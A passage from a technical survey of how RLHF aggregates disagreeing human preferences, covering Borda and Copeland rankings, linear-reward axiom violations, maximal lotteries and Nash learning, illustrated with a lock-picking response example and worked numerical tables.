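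For a developer, the source of the comparisons may matter more than the choice between Borda and a maximal lottery. Fresh samples from the model about to undergo RLHF are safer than an old dataset of other models' responses. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows users new and highly ranked models more often.

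### What richer questions recover

The lower bound of K assumes that each annotator answers one question. Asking the same person twice can distinguish populations that otherwise look identical. For example, annotators might agree with each other 73% of the time because they often make mistakes or because they hold firm but different preferences. If each person judged the pair again with no memory of the first answer, the error-prone annotators would repeat their choice 73% of the time, while those with firm preferences would always repeat it.

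People do remember their answers, so in practice the second question has to be about different responses, and the analysis needs assumptions that link the two. Halpern and colleagues report results by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and by Luise Ge and colleagues for models in which utility is a linear function of a response's features. In these models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences in the population. A developer could then pursue goals other than average utility, such as *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities, which favors widely shared benefits. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but it has higher Nash welfare.

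Borda and maximal lotteries don't take advantage of data with two or more comparisons per person. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with such data, the lower bound of K still applies to every rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Both rules satisfy this condition. To do better, a rule must use information about which answers came from the same person, which a pooled table of pairwise shares doesn't record.

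Another option is to ask people to choose the best of three responses. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues in which the answers identify people's utilities almost completely, again under structural conditions. Three-way questions help because two populations with identical pairwise shares can still differ in how often each response is chosen as the best of three.

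Developers could also record how long people take to decide. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates as a random walk. The walk drifts at a speed v equal to the difference in utility between the options, and the person decides when it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The choices alone follow a Bradley–Terry model, and the response times add information about the strength of preferences, since quick decisions indicate strong ones.

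In the college assistant example, suppose that b = 1, that the 20% of students who are low-income have a drift of 3 toward the response about grants, and that the other 80% have a drift of 0.5 away from it. Only 41% of choices favor the grant response, although the average drift toward it is 0.2. But the low-income students decide almost three times as fast, and that difference in speed makes it possible to recover the average drift.

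Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time and give it a positive or negative sign according to the choice. The average of these signed weights is an unbiased estimate of the average drift. The weight depends on the boundary b, which they estimate from the fastest decisions, because how rare very quick choices are depends mainly on how much evidence people require. Annotators can remain anonymous and answer only once each. On synthetic data and a dataset of choices between earlier and later payments, the method matched one given the boundary in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased regardless of the amount of data.

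Standard preference datasets don't include response times. Comparing two long answers also takes much more reading than comparing two sums of money, and reading time is weak evidence of preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for such delays and for annotators with different boundaries, but their main results assume that everyone shares one boundary. If careful annotators wait for more evidence than hasty ones, their slower responses could be wrongly counted as signs of indifference.

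A developer may also know which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on this information. With one comparison per person, their algorithm achieves a distortion close to K in every group at once, measured against the best single distribution of responses for that group. If almost all members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF, which uses the same policy for everyone. When group membership is unrelated to preferences, K remains the limit.

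But separate answers for separate groups aren't always desirable. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives truth and safety as areas where one policy for everyone may be better.

### Decisions that affect several people

Personalization doesn't help when one decision affects several people, such as the choice of who receives a donated kidney. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this case and assume that the developer has already estimated each person's preferences separately. They describe each option by a list of features, and person n's utility is the dot product of those features and a preference vector θ_n.

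For a choice z between two options, let α_z be the difference between their features and p_z the probability that the model picks the first option. The *impact* of the model is

$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

averaged over the choices it will face. Person n's gain, compared with a model that chooses at random, is simply θ_n · ψ. The possible impacts form a convex set, so maximizing the total gain is a linear optimization problem, even though the gain is a complicated function of the model's own parameters. Once the best impact is known, the developer can convert it back into parameters.

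This framework can easily include limits on harm. Suppose a model faces two equally common kinds of choice, and one person's preferences over them are (4, 1) while another's are (−3, 2). If the model settles both kinds in the direction that maximizes the total gain, the first person gains 1.25 and the second loses 0.25. If the developer requires that nobody lose, the best model settles the first kind of choice in the first person's favor only five times out of six. The first person then gains 0.92 and the second gains 0, so protecting the second person lowers the total by about 8%. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate such trade-offs with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

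The calculation assumes that the size of each θ_n reflects how much that person cares. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to one person's choices can't confirm this, because someone who cares twice as much as another person produces the same data as someone who cares no more but chooses more consistently. Even with unlimited comparisons from every individual, the developer would still have to decide how much each person's utility should count.

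## When one set of parameters must score every response

The Borda theorem for Bradley–Terry training assumes that each response's score can be set independently. In a real reward model, one set of parameters scores every response to every prompt, so changing the parameters to raise one score also shifts others. Sharing parameters allows the model to generalize, but it can also make the model rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

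### Which rankings a linear reward can produce

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest reward of this kind. Each response a has a known list of d features, written as a vector x_a, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(a)=\langle\theta,x_a\rangle=\theta_1x_{a,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{a,d}$$

Training adjusts only the weights θ. Developers can build a reward model this way by keeping a pretrained language model's internal representation of the text (its *embedding*) fixed and training a single linear layer on top. Halpern and colleagues point out that in many settings developers train the embedding too, so the linear model is a simplified special case.

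In Ge and colleagues' *linear social choice* framework, each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, with personal weights that the developer doesn't know. A voting rule must return a ranking that some θ can produce, and usually no θ can produce most rankings. With two features, θ is a direction in the plane, and the ranking changes only when θ turns past a perpendicular to the line through two responses. Ten responses in general position have 45 such lines, and θ passes a perpendicular to each one twice in a full turn, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are achievable.

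Suppose the only feature in the lock-picking example is how much a response reveals about the technique: 0 for the refusal B, 1 for the clumsy explanation C and 2 for the clear explanation A. The only possible strict rankings are then A, C, B and B, C, A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the fifteen pairwise votes gives the feature a weight of about 0.13, which produces A, C, B. Two of the five annotators share this ranking, but the other three prefer B to C.

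A second feature would solve this problem, because weights on two features can give any rewards, up to a shared constant, to three responses that don't lie on a line. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features, so fitting rewards for nine responses to a single prompt is rarely difficult. But the same weights must also score the responses to every other prompt. Four responses have three independent reward differences, so 768 features can fit arbitrary rewards for at most 256 prompts with four responses each, far fewer than the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

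### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues consider every rule that chooses θ by minimizing a loss of the form

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{a\neq b} n(a\text{ over }b)\;\ell\left(r(b)-r(a)\right)$$

where n(a over b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b. The Bradley–Terry loss is the case ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). Their theorem covers any function ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. This includes the hinge and exponential losses. Every such rule violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on some profile, even when the developer has complete rankings from every annotator. (In this setting, majority consistency applies only when some θ can produce the majority's ranking.)

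With free scores and the same complete data, Bradley–Terry training can violate majority consistency but not Pareto optimality.

The proof starts with three responses that have two features each: a at (2,1), b at (1,1) and c at (0,0). Two of three annotators rank them a, b, c, and the third ranks them c, b, a. Every pairwise comparison therefore splits 2–1, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the rewards are evenly spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Since a and b differ only by 1 in the first feature, its weight θ₁ must be 0.47. The reward for b is the sum of the two weights and must also be 0.47, so the second feature's weight is zero.

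Next, give each response a slightly shifted copy. The copies a′ and b′ have a little less of the first feature. The copy c′ also has less of the first feature but slightly more of the second. Two annotators rank the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All three annotators prefer c′ to c. With a shift of 0.1, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives θ = (0.42, 0.09) and these rewards:

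| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |

The fitted reward puts c above c′, against everyone's judgment. The majority's ranking is achievable, for example with weights (0.5, 2), so this is also a violation of majority consistency. (The paper prints (1,1) as the majority's weights, which would rank c above c′, but the theorem survives the correction.)

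To rank c′ above c, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. Then b's lead over c would be more than three times a's lead over b, although both contests split 2–1. The fit would rank c′ and c correctly but predict many other pairs badly. As the copies move closer to their originals, the six-response loss approaches four times the three-response loss plus a constant. The best θ therefore approaches (0.47, 0), and the reversal persists however small the shift.

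Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that four responses are enough to cause this reversal and compare the cause to a limited budget. If the annotators agreed on everything, training could keep scaling up the weights θ until the reward predicted every comparison with near certainty. When they disagree, the loss on each disputed pair penalizes large reward gaps in either direction, which limits the size of θ. Pairs whose responses are far apart in feature space, or differ in a common direction, then have the most influence on θ. The responses c′ and c are close together and differ in an unusual direction, so this pair has little influence. An explicit limit on the length of θ can cause the same reversal with a single annotator and three responses, so regularization could also cause such errors.

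### Why majority verdicts are not enough

One possible fix is to discard the vote counts and train only on which response the majority preferred in each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. If some θ agrees with every majority, multiplying it by a large number brings the total loss as close to its lower limit as desired. Any other ranking gets at least one majority wrong and has a loss of at least ℓ(0) on that pair. In the six-response example, this method ranks c′ above c.

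But it doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, and neither does any other linear rule that uses only the directions of the majorities. Ge and colleagues prove this with nine responses and four features. Four responses, p₁ to p₄, each have 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest. Another four, n₁ to n₄, have −1 instead of 1. The ninth, x, has 1/5 for every feature and beats all the others by majority.

Any rule that scores responses with a linear reward must rank some other response above x. The reward of x is a fifth of the sum of four weights, which is always less than the largest absolute value among those weights. One of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that absolute value.

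Suppose a rule ranks p₁ above x. Ge and colleagues construct five annotators who produce the same majorities and who each rank one of p₂, p₃ and p₄ first and x second. Every annotator prefers x to p₁, so the rule reverses a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues give a similar profile for every other response the rule could have ranked above x. A rule that uses only the majorities returns the same ranking for all these profiles, so it must violate Pareto optimality on at least one.

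If each response could be scored independently, this problem would not arise, because the rule could put x first. This is why ordinary Copeland satisfies both properties.

Using the vote counts doesn't automatically help either. *Linear Kemeny* chooses the achievable ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. It satisfies majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues show with 20 responses and six annotators that it can still reverse a unanimous preference. In their example, seven preferences form a loop, so no weights can satisfy all of them. All six annotators agree on one preference, which affects one pair of responses. Each of the other six preferences affects three pairs, and one annotator opposes it. Reversing the unanimous preference adds six disagreements, while reversing any of the others adds fifteen and removes three, so Linear Kemeny reverses the unanimous one.

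### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues then design a rule that satisfies both properties. *Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality* (LCPO) requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some θ can place there, given the unanimous preferences and the places already filled.

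Each of these checks is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. For every pair in which a must rank above b, it requires

$$\langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle\ge 1$$

and looks for a θ that meets all the requirements. The 1 only sets the scale, since multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. The whole procedure takes a number of linear programs proportional to m² for m responses.

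In the nine-response example, x has the highest Copeland score, but the first check shows that it can't be ranked at the top. The next candidates are p₁ and p₂, tied with six wins each. If every annotator prefers x to p₁, then p₁ can't be ranked at the top either, and the rule chooses p₂.

LCPO has four guarantees:

- It satisfies Pareto optimality.
- It satisfies pairwise majority consistency. The Copeland ranking is then the majority's ranking, and LCPO returns it whenever it is achievable.
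- A response that most annotators rank first comes first.
- If the winning response moves up in an annotator's ranking, it still wins.

Like ordinary Copeland, it does not satisfy reinforcement for rankings.

Applying the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which response in each pair the majority prefers, but not the complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information by sampling. That seems realistic for clear majorities but harder for unanimity. If 3% of the population disagree with a preference, a sample of 100 annotators will include none of them about 5% of the time, and the preference will look unanimous when it isn't.

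It is also unclear how LCPO would fit into training. Its guarantees cover the responses that annotators have judged, and any θ that ranks those correctly satisfies them. Two such θs can rank new responses differently and leave different gaps between rewards, and those gaps determine how far the policy moves. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and didn't set out to outperform existing training methods.

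### Richer rewards and better-spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can still fail when the annotators remain linear but the reward can be any polynomial up to a fixed degree d, even with only two features and three annotators. Their construction places d + 1 responses on each of d lines, at positions chosen so that the best degree-d polynomial is a linear function. That function then reverses a close pair of responses in the same way as c and c′. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that this result extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

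These examples need more responses as the reward becomes more flexible. The polynomial construction uses d(d+1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The network construction uses 27 for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10. A large enough model can therefore handle any particular example, but the general problem remains because no fixed model can set the score of every possible response independently.

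Hollender and Kraiczy also show that Pareto optimality can be guaranteed under certain conditions on the data. In the linear model, an annotator's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the two responses compared are always the same distance apart, and at least two annotators have different directions. This holds even for pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

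The proof relies on the symmetry of such data. For θ of a fixed length, an annotator's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If θ reverses a preference that all annotators share, mixing θ with the direction of that preference gives a vector of the same length that makes a smaller angle with every annotator's weights. That vector has a lower loss, so θ wasn't the minimum.

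Covering directions evenly isn't enough if distances vary. Developers can equalize the distances by rescaling the feature differences before computing the loss, but evening out the directions may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Covering every direction in an embedding with thousands of dimensions seems unrealistic, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons an approximate version would need.

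Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the result to follow the first group completely, and a shift of two percentage points would switch it to the second. A developer may well prefer something in between, which minimizing the loss tends to produce.

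### What a finer representation changes

The embedding also determines which responses the reward model can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, compare a reward model's loss with that of a perfect predictor of every pairwise share, and split the difference into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\right]$$

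Here p is the true pairwise share, p̂ is the model's prediction, and p̃ is the average of p over all pairs with the same embedding. The first part, the *embedding loss*, measures how much p varies among pairs with the same embedding. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how badly a single score per response fits the averages p̃.

In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with a share of 2/3. An embedding hides part of the cycle if it gives the first and third responses the same features. Separating all three exposes it, but no scores can reproduce a cycle, because the three reward differences around it must add up to zero, while matching the shares would require them to add up to 3 log 2.

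Dong and colleagues conclude that richer embeddings reduce the first part of the loss but can increase the second. In their experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of dimensions.

Despite this trade-off, a richer embedding need not make the best possible fit worse. In the three-response example, the total is 0.057 per pair with either embedding. In general, if a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, any reward built on the coarser one is still available, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. Any increase in the total must come from incomplete fitting or from restrictions on the reward, such as the limits on predicted probabilities that the paper's lower bound assumes. The more reliable finding is that a better embedding can't remove the conflict among annotators.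 Dong and colleagues also show that training the embedding and the reward together is not guaranteed to reduce either source of loss from one round to the next.

### A correction for each response

LCPO depends on the assumption that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. Without it, there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case LCPO returns nothing. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption and add a separate correction ε to each response's reward:

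$$r(a)=\langle\theta,x_a\rangle+\varepsilon_a$$

Suppose three responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the desired ranking is b, c, a. No weight on the feature can produce this ranking, but a weight of 1 with a correction of 1.001 added to b's score can.

A linear program then finds the smallest total correction that puts every required pair in the right order by at least a margin η. The required pairs are all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as the method can keep after removing some to break cycles. Each weight must stay between −1 and 1, since otherwise the program could avoid corrections by scaling θ up.

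This program always has a solution, whatever the features and however annotators form their preferences, because the corrections alone can produce any ranking. The corrected rewards satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and they rank a Condorcet winner first if one exists.

The corrections are all zero exactly when some θ within the limits achieves the margin η on every required pair. A positive correction therefore doesn't prove that no linear reward can produce the ranking, since a smaller margin might have worked. If there are at most d + 1 responses and they are in general position, some linear reward satisfies every required pair.

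The guarantees don't generalize to new responses. Each correction applies to a single response, so a response that appears after training has none, and only θ can score it. Without the corrections, θ may violate the preferences they repaired. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one annotator and four responses in which the program's θ reverses four of the six pairs, although a weight with the opposite sign would reverse only two. They propose a second program that also penalizes θ for each required pair on which it falls short of the margin. This program finds the better weight in the example, but it requires larger corrections.

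### How often unanimous preferences are reversed

One objection is that the theorems describe only worst cases. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they consider the failure worth studying because it means ignoring the strongest possible sign of consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy instead treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A handful of principles will often favor the same response in a pair, and a violation then gives the higher reward to the response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

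The reversals in the proofs are small, though. In the six-response example, c scores only 0.04 higher than c′. Further training would change the odds between them by about 4% at β = 1 and about 46% at β = 0.1.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on real rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They turned each statement into 768 features with a fixed embedding, and in some tests reduced these to fewer. The table compares a linear Bradley–Terry fit with their second program, using θ without the corrections:

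| Questions | Features | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed: linear program | All required pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry | All required pairs reversed: linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 14.9% | 13.7% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| 500 | 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 25.7% | 23.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 13.3% |
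| 500 | 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 17.5% | 1.4% |

So reversals of unanimous preferences also happen outside specially constructed examples. A fully trained Bradley–Terry model with free scores and complete rankings would reverse none of these preferences, so the errors come from the shared weights or from incomplete training. The many majority violations are harder to interpret because free scores would also produce some of them.

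For a fixed number of questions, reversals of unanimous preferences become rarer as the number of features grows. This suggests that a large reward model with a trainable embedding would reverse few of the unanimous preferences in its training data, although nobody in this line of work has tested such a model.

The linear program's advantage is less clear than its results with 768 features suggest. It reverses fewer required pairs overall than Bradley–Terry in every row, but more unanimous pairs in three of the five rows. The comparison may also be unfair to Bradley–Terry, because the optimizer stopped after at most 100 iterations and had to keep each weight between −1 and 1.

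More importantly, Nasipuri and colleagues count violations on the same rankings they used for fitting. With 768 weights and about 3,000 pairs, a method that directly penalizes violations can do well partly by memorizing. A reward model mostly scores responses that no annotator has seen, and neither method's violation rate has been measured on those.

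## Training methods that follow the majority

In the lock-picking example, three of the five annotators prefer B, the refusal, to both explanations, yet Bradley–Terry training on all fifteen comparisons ranks A first. A developer who wants the majority's choice to win can replace the votes on each pair with the majority's preference before fitting the reward. The developer can also drop the single score and train the policy directly on the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair.

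### Training on majority verdicts

Suppose several annotators judge each pair, and the developer keeps one record per pair, for the response that most of them preferred. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$L(r)=\sum_{a\text{ beats }b\text{ by majority}}\log\left(1+\exp\left(r(b)-r(a)\right)\right)$$

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that minimizing this loss ranks responses by Copeland score, the number of majority contests each one wins. The proof is almost the same as that of the Borda theorem. At the minimum, each response's predicted wins equal its recorded wins. Every recorded share is now 0 or 1, so a response's recorded wins equal the number of majority contests it wins.

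This gives the reward the properties of Copeland's rule, including Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality holds because if everyone prefers a to b, a beats b and every response that b beats, so a has at least one more win than b. These guarantees assume that training can set each score freely. With a linear reward on fixed features, only pairwise majority consistency still holds.

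On the lock-picking profile, the three verdicts are B over A, B over C and A over C. B has two wins, A has one and C has none, so B comes first. But the loss has no finite minimum, because doubling all the reward gaps always brings it closer to zero. The same happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner, since that response never loses. Training therefore needs regularization or an early stop. With a penalty of (λ/2)Σr(y)², the rewards are:

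| λ | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0 | −5.25 |

B leads A by as much as A leads C, although the first vote was 3–2 and the second was unanimous. The size of both leads depends only on λ. If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, then training at β = 1 with the first row of rewards raises the probability of B, the refusal, to 96%, compared with 73% under the standard reward.

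Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems are deliberately designed to reduce votes to majority verdicts and treat the rest of the information as noise. If a developer collects an even number of votes and discards tied pairs, some responses appear in more of the remaining comparisons than others, and the Copeland result no longer follows. Recording a tie as half a win for each response avoids this problem.

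### When each pair has only one label

Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though, in theory, it ranks by Borda score. Collecting a second label for every pair would double the cost, so they assume that developers usually collect only one. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and standard training is the same as training on majority verdicts. They conclude that standard training then satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

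The mathematics is right, but the majority in the theorem is a majority of the *labels collected*, which for each pair means one person's opinion. It needn't match the majority of the population. Suppose a different random annotator judges each pair in the lock-picking example. A always beats C, and the other two labels can come out in four ways:

| Other two labels | Probability | Fitted order |
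|---|---|---|
| B over A, B over C | 36% | B, A, C |
| A over B, B over C | 24% | A, B, C |
| A over B, C over B | 16% | A, C, B |
| B over A, C over B | 24% | Three-way tie |

A comes first 40% of the time, while B, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first only 36% of the time. If one random annotator judges all three pairs, the fitted ranking matches that person's, so B comes first 60% of the time and A 40%.

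A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. A dataset might contain a thousand variants of the lock-picking request, each with one label per pair. If the model can't distinguish the variants, it fits the average of their labels, which is close to the population's pairwise shares. The model therefore ranks by Borda score and puts A first.

A few extra labels per pair may not change this. With three random annotators per pair, the majority prefers B to A 64.8% of the time, and B to C equally often. B overtakes A in the pooled data only if these rates exceed two thirds, so A still comes first. With five annotators, the rates rise to 68.3% and B comes first. Pooling majority labels over similar prompts produces a compromise between Borda and Copeland that depends on the number of annotators per pair.

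Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental" and recommend that developers who collect several judgments per pair use majority labels. Their theorem shows little about whether existing reward models follow the majority of users.

### Maximal lotteries

Majority labels can't settle a Condorcet cycle. Suppose 20 annotators rank three new responses as follows:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
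|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | C | A | B |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | B | C |

The pairwise shares are 0.55 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.65 for C over A. Each response wins one majority contest, so majority labels give all three the same reward, and the policy stays at the reference model.

A *maximal lottery* settles such cases with a probability distribution. Write M(a,b) for the margin P(a over b) − P(b over a). A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

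$$\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,M(a,b)\,q(b)\ge 0$$

If one response is drawn from p and another from q, annotators prefer the one from p at least half the time on average. Checking this against each single response is enough. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Machine learning researchers call this solution the *von Neumann winner*.

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a two-player game. Each player names a response without seeing the other's choice, and the first player receives the margin between the two responses from the second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently.

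If there is a Condorcet winner, the optimal strategy is to name it every time. The lock-picking lottery therefore gives B a probability of 1, with or without C on the list. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest that it takes no part in:

| Response | Margin between the other two | Maximal lottery | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
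| B | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.10 | 1/6 | 0.525 |

Against this lottery, every response wins exactly half the time. For example, A faces C one sixth of the time and loses by 0.30, and it faces B half the time and wins by 0.10, so its gains and losses cancel.

B and C have equal Borda scores, and A has the lowest. If the reference model produces B and C equally often, RLHF with a weak KL penalty would produce each about half the time and almost never produce A. A model that always answered B would beat that policy 55% of the time. The lottery picks A twice as often as C because only A beats B.

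Randomizing also restores some properties that ordinary Condorcet methods lack. One is reinforcement: if the same lottery is maximal for two groups of annotators, it is maximal for the merged group, because the margins add up. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite proofs that maximal lotteries satisfy reinforcement and participation. They also cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt: if people's preferences over lotteries have a certain form, only one rule for ranking lotteries satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats all voters alike, and that rule ranks the maximal lottery first. There is also an argument based on average utility, because Gölz and colleagues showed that maximal lotteries have the lowest possible worst-case distortion.

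However, maximal lotteries are not monotonic. Suppose two of the four annotators who rank B, A, C switch to B, C, A. C now beats A with a share of 0.75 instead of 0.65, and the other pairwise shares stay the same. The lottery becomes 1/4 for A, 5/8 for B and 1/8 for C, so C's probability falls from 1/6 to 1/8 even though it gained support. Answering A is riskier when C beats it by more, so the lottery gives A less weight. This makes B more attractive, and B beats C.

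### Nash learning from human feedback

A prompt has too many possible responses to list all the margins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore trains a network that receives a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of annotators who prefer one to the other. This *preference model* can represent a cycle, because it never has to give a response a score of its own. The training then looks for

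$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ over }\pi')$$

where P(π over π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response sampled from π to one sampled from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither policy can do better by changing alone. With a fixed prompt, finitely many responses and no penalty, it is a maximal lottery.

This method can work with one vote on each pair, whereas majority labels need several. A preference model that pools single labels from many similar prompts learns the average vote shares, which are enough to identify B as the majority's choice for the lock-picking request.

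Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the equilibrium is still the maximal lottery when annotators who like two responses equally choose between them at random. They caution that habitually picking whichever response appears first would bias the equilibrium, so developers should randomize the order.

In practice, the policy learns by playing against itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization, which repeats these steps:

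1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Give each response a reward equal to its average predicted share against the other samples.
3. Update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on these rewards.

The reward in step 2 is a Borda score whose comparison distribution D is the policy itself, so it changes as the policy does, unlike the Borda rewards in standard RLHF, which stay fixed during policy training.

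The lock-picking profile shows why this leads to the majority's choice. The responses start with equal probabilities, and each update multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its expected win rate, then rescales the probabilities. At first A gains the most, because it always beats C. But A has a higher Borda score than B only while C makes up more than a fifth of the samples, and C soon falls below that. B overtakes A on the seventh update and has about 99% of the probability after 50.

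When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. If B is common, the policy shifts toward A, then toward C, then back toward B. The algorithm therefore returns an equal mixture of all the policies it passed through, which is awkward to deploy because it requires keeping many versions of a large model.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this with a KL penalty and an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. In the idealized case where training can set every probability separately, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. That equilibrium is unique and satisfies

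$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{P(y\text{ over }\pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ is the strength of the penalty. This is the formula for the best RLHF policy, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Game theorists call such a solution a quantal response equilibrium, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) lists it as the target of several Nash learning algorithms.

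### Tests on the running example

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared self-play with standard RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained language model from Google. They asked the model for its favorite color and, for each experiment, generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population. Red, blue and green correspond to the lock-picking responses A, B and C.

| Preferences | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
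|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking profile | Red, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| The same, without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Symmetrical three-way cycle | Green, always | Each color about a third of the time |

The results match the theory. Removing green changed the RLHF model's answer but not the self-play model's, and in the symmetrical cycle RLHF settled on an arbitrary color.

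The experiments tested Nash learning under unrealistic conditions. The self-play method looked up vote shares directly in the dataset, while RLHF had to train a reward model. The researchers also drew a tenth of each self-play batch uniformly from the three colors so that all of them kept appearing. Neither method used a KL penalty. The experiments left out the hard parts of a real system, such as predicting preferences between long, unfamiliar answers.

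### How often majorities form a cycle

If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery elects it, as do Copeland and the other Condorcet methods. The case for randomizing therefore depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ignoring ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that it is enough to look for cycles of three. In any longer cycle, if the third response beats the first, those two and the second form a cycle of three. If the first beats the third, leaving out the second gives a shorter cycle, and repeating this argument eventually gives a cycle of three.

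For three responses, random proportions of the six possible rankings produced a cycle in about 6% of cases. If at least three annotators each submit a random ranking of n responses, the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three annotators and at a rate closer to 1/n for larger fixed groups.

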